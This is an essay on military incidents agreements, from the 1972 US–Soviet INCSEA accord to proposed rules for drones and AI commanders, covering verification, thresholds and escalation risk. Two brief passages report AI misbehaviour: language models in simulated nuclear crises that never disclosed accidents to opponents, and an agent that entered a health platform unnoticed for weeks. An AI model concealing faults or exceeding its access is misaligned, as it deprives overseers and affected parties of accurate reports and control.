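- not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at their bridges
- not perform aerobatics over ships
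- give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Raynova (2016) explains in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* that simulated attacks include aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side. A sailor can see where a gun is pointing without knowing what the other ship's captain intends. Before 1972, an aimed gun might have meant a drill, a taunt or a real attack. If both navies stopped aiming guns as a drill or a taunt, an aimed gun became a much more reliable warning of a real attack.

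The agreement also gave captains a way to explain what their ships were doing. In its first year, the two navies created a set of ship-to-ship signals, including one that meant the ship was doing oceanographic work.

Complaints went through naval attachés, the officers posted to each embassy, and then to an annual meeting. The American navy stamped papers for these meetings "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY," according to the U.S. Naval Institute. At one meeting, a Soviet admiral admitted that a Soviet pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. This would have been much harder to say in public.

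The meetings continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around the USS Harlan County, a landing ship that was watching Soviet exercises. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon legal adviser argued against this, saying that the review was the proper place to seek redress and that the Soviet Union might treat a delay as a breach (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The Americans went to Moscow in May but declined the more lavish social events.

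### Whether incidents fell

Pedrozo reports that the number of incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. He takes these figures from an article by a retired American admiral and does not explain what counted as an incident, so they are better evidence that incidents fell than of how far they fell. He also notes that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War of 1973 without a serious incident.

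Better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the fall. But relations were poor again by 1983, when Navy Secretary John Lehman said that the United States had raised patterns of Soviet harassment at the annual meetings "and those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said incidents were much rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Other governments seem to have found the arrangement useful, since eleven other NATO members eventually signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

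The agreement did not end the harassment. Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships in the Black Sea in 1988, and the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea* mentions more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* argues that the agreement changed the form of the tension between the superpowers without easing it. That could be true even if the agreement prevented many collisions.

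The American experience with China suggests that the written rules only partly explain the agreement's success. The United States and China set up regular consultations on maritime safety in 1998 and agreed in 2014 not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other, but dangerous encounters have continued. The U.S. Naval Institute gives several reasons. The two countries disagree about which waters are international. They now publicise each other's misconduct, so an admiral is unlikely to admit a mistake. And Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to command US forces in the region, said he believed Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive.

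If he was right, no agreement about accidents would stop them. Similarly, an agreement on AI systems could help if one state hits the armoured truck by mistake, or without realising what it is for, but would do little against a state that has decided to blind its opponent before an invasion.

Even the original agreement's annual reviews may have lapsed. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) announced a review in May 2021, and neither side appears to have announced one since. High-level military dialogue stopped later that year. The two countries agreed in February 2026 to restore it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026).

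### The proposal for autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). The agreement would set rules for how drones and other autonomous systems behave near a rival's forces, mainly at sea and in the air. States could also tell each other where they plan to send such systems, consult about incidents and set up a hotline.

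The main argument for basing these agreements on a drone's behaviour is that outsiders can observe it but cannot inspect the drone's software. A rule that drones must stay 500 metres from crewed ships is therefore easier to check than a rule about how they choose targets. A software correction after a review meeting could also reach every drone at once, whereas an admiral has to retrain crews. But a later update could undo the correction without anyone noticing.

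Horowitz and Scharre would like the rules to be self-enforcing, so that a state that breaks them harms itself. Their example is the ban on faking surrender, since an army that fakes surrender teaches its enemy not to accept real ones. An equivalent for drones might be a distress light that protects a malfunctioning drone from attack. If a state used the light to sneak drones past a warship, its rival would soon start shooting at every drone that showed one.

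They also describe how such rules can fail. For centuries, prize law governed how warships could stop and seize merchant ships. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to follow it, which exposed them to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. States would probably abandon a rule for drones just as quickly if obeying it meant losing battles.

Even without a treaty, a state could announce that its autonomous systems will fire only if fired upon. If every state did this, no machine would start a fight as long as each one recognised attacks correctly. A single false detection would be enough to break the arrangement, because the machines wrongly fired upon could then fire back. Waiting to be hit is also dangerous at sea, where missiles give a large advantage to whoever attacks effectively first, as Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, points out in CNAS's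 *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024).

Official progress has been slow. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* still describes an autonomous incidents agreement as a possibility, though sixty countries have endorsed a broader political declaration on responsible military AI. In *AI and International Security*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute in 2023, Puscas mapped the risks to prepare for such measures but did not propose any. Most of the detailed work has been private. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study the agreement's feasibility, and a workshop where one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before.

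Governments could more easily close gaps in existing agreements. Shugart (2024) writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the Russian fighter's conduct in the 2023 Black Sea collision would have violated the 1972 agreement if the American drone had had a crew. The 2014 agreement between the United States and China also appears to exclude uncrewed warships. It has a rule against shining lasers at people but none against blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link.

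### What an agreement on attacks could contain

Horowitz and Scharre's proposal is mostly about how autonomous systems behave, not how a state should respond when somebody destroys one. An agreement on attacks would need to say how serious each kind of loss is. The two states on the disputed coast might agree on something like this:

| What the attacker hits | Strongest first response the owner promises |
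|---|---|
| One unarmed drone over the sea | A protest and a demand for compensation |
| An armed drone, or several drones in one attack | Destroying the weapon that fired, if it still threatens them |
| An uncrewed command vehicle on land | A limited strike, after a waiting period |
| Anything with people aboard, or part of a nuclear warning system | No agreed limit |

With these limits, each side would know what to expect. If the attacker's officers knew that the truck was in the third row, they could no longer assume that destroying it was as minor as shooting down a drone. The limits would not make a response lawful, since a state would still need a legal right to use force.

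The 1989 *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* is a precedent for protecting command systems. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's command and control networks in peacetime in ways that could injure personnel or damage equipment.

The table below sets out how each side could check the main parts of an agreement, and how the other could cheat.

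| Provision | What a rival could check | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of target | Whether anyone attacks a listed site | List ordinary equipment as vital, or respond more harshly than promised |
| Markings or signals of autonomy | Lights, paint and radio broadcasts, compared with radar | Mark an autonomous drone as remotely piloted, or the reverse |
| Duty to report loss of control | When the warning came, and how the drone moved afterwards | Hide a fault, or blame one for an attack it ordered |
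| Waiting period before retaliation | The time between the loss and the first strike | Prepare a larger attack while waiting, or strike early and claim an emergency |
| Hotline | Regular test calls | Refuse to answer, or give the job to someone who knows nothing |

The promised responses are the hardest part to verify. CNAS lists a state's reaction to losing a drone among the things that nobody can readily check in advance, because it depends on intentions that may change. A government could sincerely promise restraint and then break the promise under public pressure. Inspectors of nuclear weapons had an easier task because they were checking physical objects rather than a government's future behavior. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside.

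Horowitz and Scharre warn that states would need strong reasons to mark their autonomous systems truthfully. An owner may have a reason to lie, because people are more willing to shoot at a drone than at a crewed aircraft, and a label reading "autonomous" could attract fire. The label might also be out of date, since many systems can switch between remote control and autonomy during a flight. It may be better to signal what a drone is about to do, as ships did under the 1972 agreement. If a drone broadcasts that it will hold its course for ten minutes, anyone with a radar can check whether it does.

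A duty to report loss of control would follow another Cold War example, the 1988 *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, under which the superpowers told each other in advance about ballistic missile launches. Shugart suggests having a way to communicate that an uncrewed system has "gone rogue". To discourage false reports, the agreement could let the other side shoot down any drone that its owner has reported as out of control. A state that wanted to disguise an attack as a malfunction would then have to warn the target beforehand and allow it to shoot the drone down.

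Silence about faults would be harder to prevent. None of the language models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises disclosed an accident to its opponent, so a navy should not leave the decision to disclose to its AI commander. The software could automatically report every fault to an officer responsible for telling the other side. The time limit for telling them would have to start when the owner discovers the fault, which may be long after it occurs. OpenAI, for example, did not notice for weeks that its agent had entered an Australian health platform.

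A waiting period would mainly restrain machines. In the Oil Platforms case, the United States took three or four days to respond to each attack, so a 24-hour wait would not have delayed it. The wait could have a large effect on a system that can retaliate in seconds. The rule would need exceptions for shooting down incoming missiles and for responding to continuing attacks. These exceptions are also the most likely excuses for breaking the rule, since a state could describe almost any early strike as a response to an attack still under way.

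A hotline works only if both sides keep it open when relations are bad. CNAS writes that China seems to regard military communication links as a reward for less hostile behaviour, and so may cut them when they would be most useful. The person who answers also needs quick access to the AI commander's records. Without them, that person can't tell a caller whether somebody ordered a drone to ram a patrol boat.

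Finally, the agreement would have to cover machines outside the armed forces. Pedrozo objected to an American agreement with China partly because civilian and law-enforcement vessels did most of the harassing, and a deal between navies would not have bound them. In 2009, for example, two Chinese cargo ships directed by the government tried to snag a cable that the American surveillance ship Impeccable was towing. A state could likewise leave the riskiest drone flights to a contractor.

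### An illustrative calculation

An agreement can be worthwhile without preventing every misunderstanding. The following invented figures illustrate how quickly small risks add up and what might reduce them.

Suppose two rival systems assess 50 incidents. In each incident there is a 2 percent chance that at least one system misreads how serious it is, and a mistake in one incident does not make a mistake in another more likely. If p is the chance of a misreading in one incident and n is the number of incidents, the chance of at least one misreading is:

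1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that both systems assess a single incident correctly. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that they assess all of them correctly, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one error. With p = 0.02 and n = 50, that chance is 64 percent. Human reviewers can lower p by catching some errors.

| Review | Chance of an uncaught misreading per incident | Chance of at least one in 50 incidents |
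|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 64% |
| Reviewers catch 80% of misreadings | 0.4% | 18% |
| Reviewers mostly defer and catch 20% | 1.6% | 55% |

Reviewers who mostly defer to the software achieve very little. Whether reviewers catch 80 percent of its errors or 20 percent depends on their having time, independent evidence and the authority to disagree.

An agreement could reduce both p, the chance of misreading an incident, and n, the number of incidents. Rules about keeping a distance might cut n from 50 to 20, the same proportional fall that Pedrozo reports after 1972. If clear classes of target also cut p to 1 percent, the chance of at least one misreading would be 18 percent without review. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the remaining errors would lower it to about 4 percent.

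The formula no longer works if the errors have a common cause. Suppose each system misreads 1 percent of incidents, which gives roughly the 2 percent used above. If their errors are independent, the chance that both misread the same incident at least once in 50 incidents is only 0.5 percent. If both states use similar models that make exactly the same mistakes, that chance rises to 39 percent. The chance of any misreading at all falls from 64 to 39 percent, but every misreading then affects both sides. When only one system overreacts, the other side may still respond calmly and give it time to correct the error, a check that is lost when both overreact to the same event.

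A model that mistakes drones returning home for an attack may also do so every time they return, so one flaw could produce ten false alarms in a month. Having a second copy of the model review the first would not help much, because it would probably make the same mistake. Even models from different companies may be less independent than they seem. In Epstein's test of AI umpires, replacing one company's model with another's changed few additional results.

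### Attacks just below the line

The main objection to publishing a threshold is that a rival learns how much it can get away with. If the owner of the drones announces that it will only protest the loss of one drone, the rival may shoot down one every week. A vague threshold might make the rival more careful, because it could not be sure that the owner would treat the next loss as minor.

The border between India and China provides some evidence for both sides of this debate. The two countries had agreed not to use firearms there, and when their troops clashed in 2020, they fought mostly with fists and clubs. CNAS suggests that the agreements may have prevented further deaths. But soldiers still died in fighting that stayed just below the agreed threshold.

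The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that clear lines are easier to keep. Enemies who struggle to negotiate need limits that both can recognise without discussion, such as a river, a border or the difference between some and none. One of his examples was poison gas in the Second World War. "No gas" was a simple rule, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. By the same reasoning, "no attacks on anything on land" is a better rule than "no serious attacks on important AI systems". *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likewise lists clarity about the desired restraint among the conditions for a feasible agreement.

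Schelling also knew that rivals test limits. He compared them to a child who is told not to go in the water, dips his feet in, and gradually wades further. Limits are easiest to erode this way when each step differs only slightly from the last. A limit of ten drones a month is easy to erode because the eleventh drone is no different from the tenth. A missile that lands on the coast is plainly different from one that hits a drone over the sea, so a limit drawn between them is harder to erode. Schelling's argument is therefore a reason to place the line at a natural break, rather than just announce a number.

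The most obvious threshold, between attacks that kill people and attacks that do not, works badly for AI commanders. An attack on the empty truck kills nobody but may be far more serious for the owner than losing several drones. A line at the coast would protect the truck without anyone having to decide how important it was.

A president can threaten to respond to a "serious" attack without defining the word, but a programmer who builds that policy into software has to define it or leave a language model to interpret it. Each side may then have a precise threshold that it hasn't told the other about. If the attacker's system predicts that the owner will tolerate the loss of five drones, but the owner's system treats the third loss as the start of an offensive, the attack could cause inadvertent escalation. A government could keep some of the benefits of ambiguity by promising to respond to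 a certain act without saying exactly how.

The value of a published threshold depends on how many extra attacks it encourages and how much it lowers each attack's risk of escalating. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rival facing a vague threshold attacks twice a year and each attack has a 5 percent chance of escalating. The yearly risk of escalation is just under 10 percent. If a clear threshold raises the number of attacks to six but lowers the risk of each to 1 percent, the yearly risk falls to about 6 percent. At 1 percent per attack, the clear threshold is riskier than the vague one only if the rival attacks more than ten times a year.

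More attacks on drones might even help in some crises. Shugart describes uncrewed systems as a possible "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, because a state can show resolve by destroying one without killing anybody. He therefore expects that both sides might set the rules aside in a full-blown crisis. This argument is much weaker for an AI commander, because losing it could leave its owner unable to see what the attacker does next.

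### Repeated small attacks

An agreement could discourage repeated attacks by adding them up, so that the third drone lost in a month counts as more serious than the first. But the rival would then know that it could safely destroy two a month. The governments would also have to agree on who was responsible for each loss before they could count it, which is the same problem raised by the accumulation of incidents in the Oil Platforms case.

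It might be better to require payment for every attack, however small. In Lin-Greenberg's wargame, a player joked about sending the enemy a bill for a lost Predator. An agreement could make such bills mandatory, with a fixed price for each type of drone. The rival could then no longer attack below the threshold for free, and the owner would have a response other than force. But the price might not deter a rich state, and a state that denied firing the missile would not pay.

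Under the 1972 agreement, the two sides dealt with patterns of behaviour at annual meetings. That worked for harassment that went on for years, but a state that is losing a drone every week cannot wait for the next meeting. A review within a few days of every third loss would be more useful. Its records could remain confidential so either side could admit a fault without embarrassment.

### Which machines matter

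A rival could use a list of protected AI commanders to choose targets. If a state tells its rival that a particular armoured truck carries an AI directing a hundred drones, the rival is less likely to destroy the truck by mistake but would know to target it in an invasion. If the state keeps this secret, it cannot reasonably expect the rival to treat the truck differently from any other vehicle.

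The owner could list ten identical trucks when only one contains the AI commander. A single missile would then have a one in ten chance of hitting the right truck, and all ten would have the same protection. But if both states listed everything they owned, the list would mean nothing. A limit on the number of entries would force each side to choose what it most wants to protect.

A threshold based on location avoids much of this problem. If the two states agree not to attack anything on land, the owner can protect the truck without revealing its purpose or even its existence. But an AI commander on a ship would have no special protection, and owners might move weapons ashore to exploit the rule.

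Another option is for each state to give the other an encrypted list of a fixed number of vital machines and keep the key. If an attack destroyed one of them, the owner could unlock that entry to prove that it had considered the machine vital before the attack. This would make the owner's claim more believable to officials trying to stop a crisis, but it would not warn the crew about to fire.
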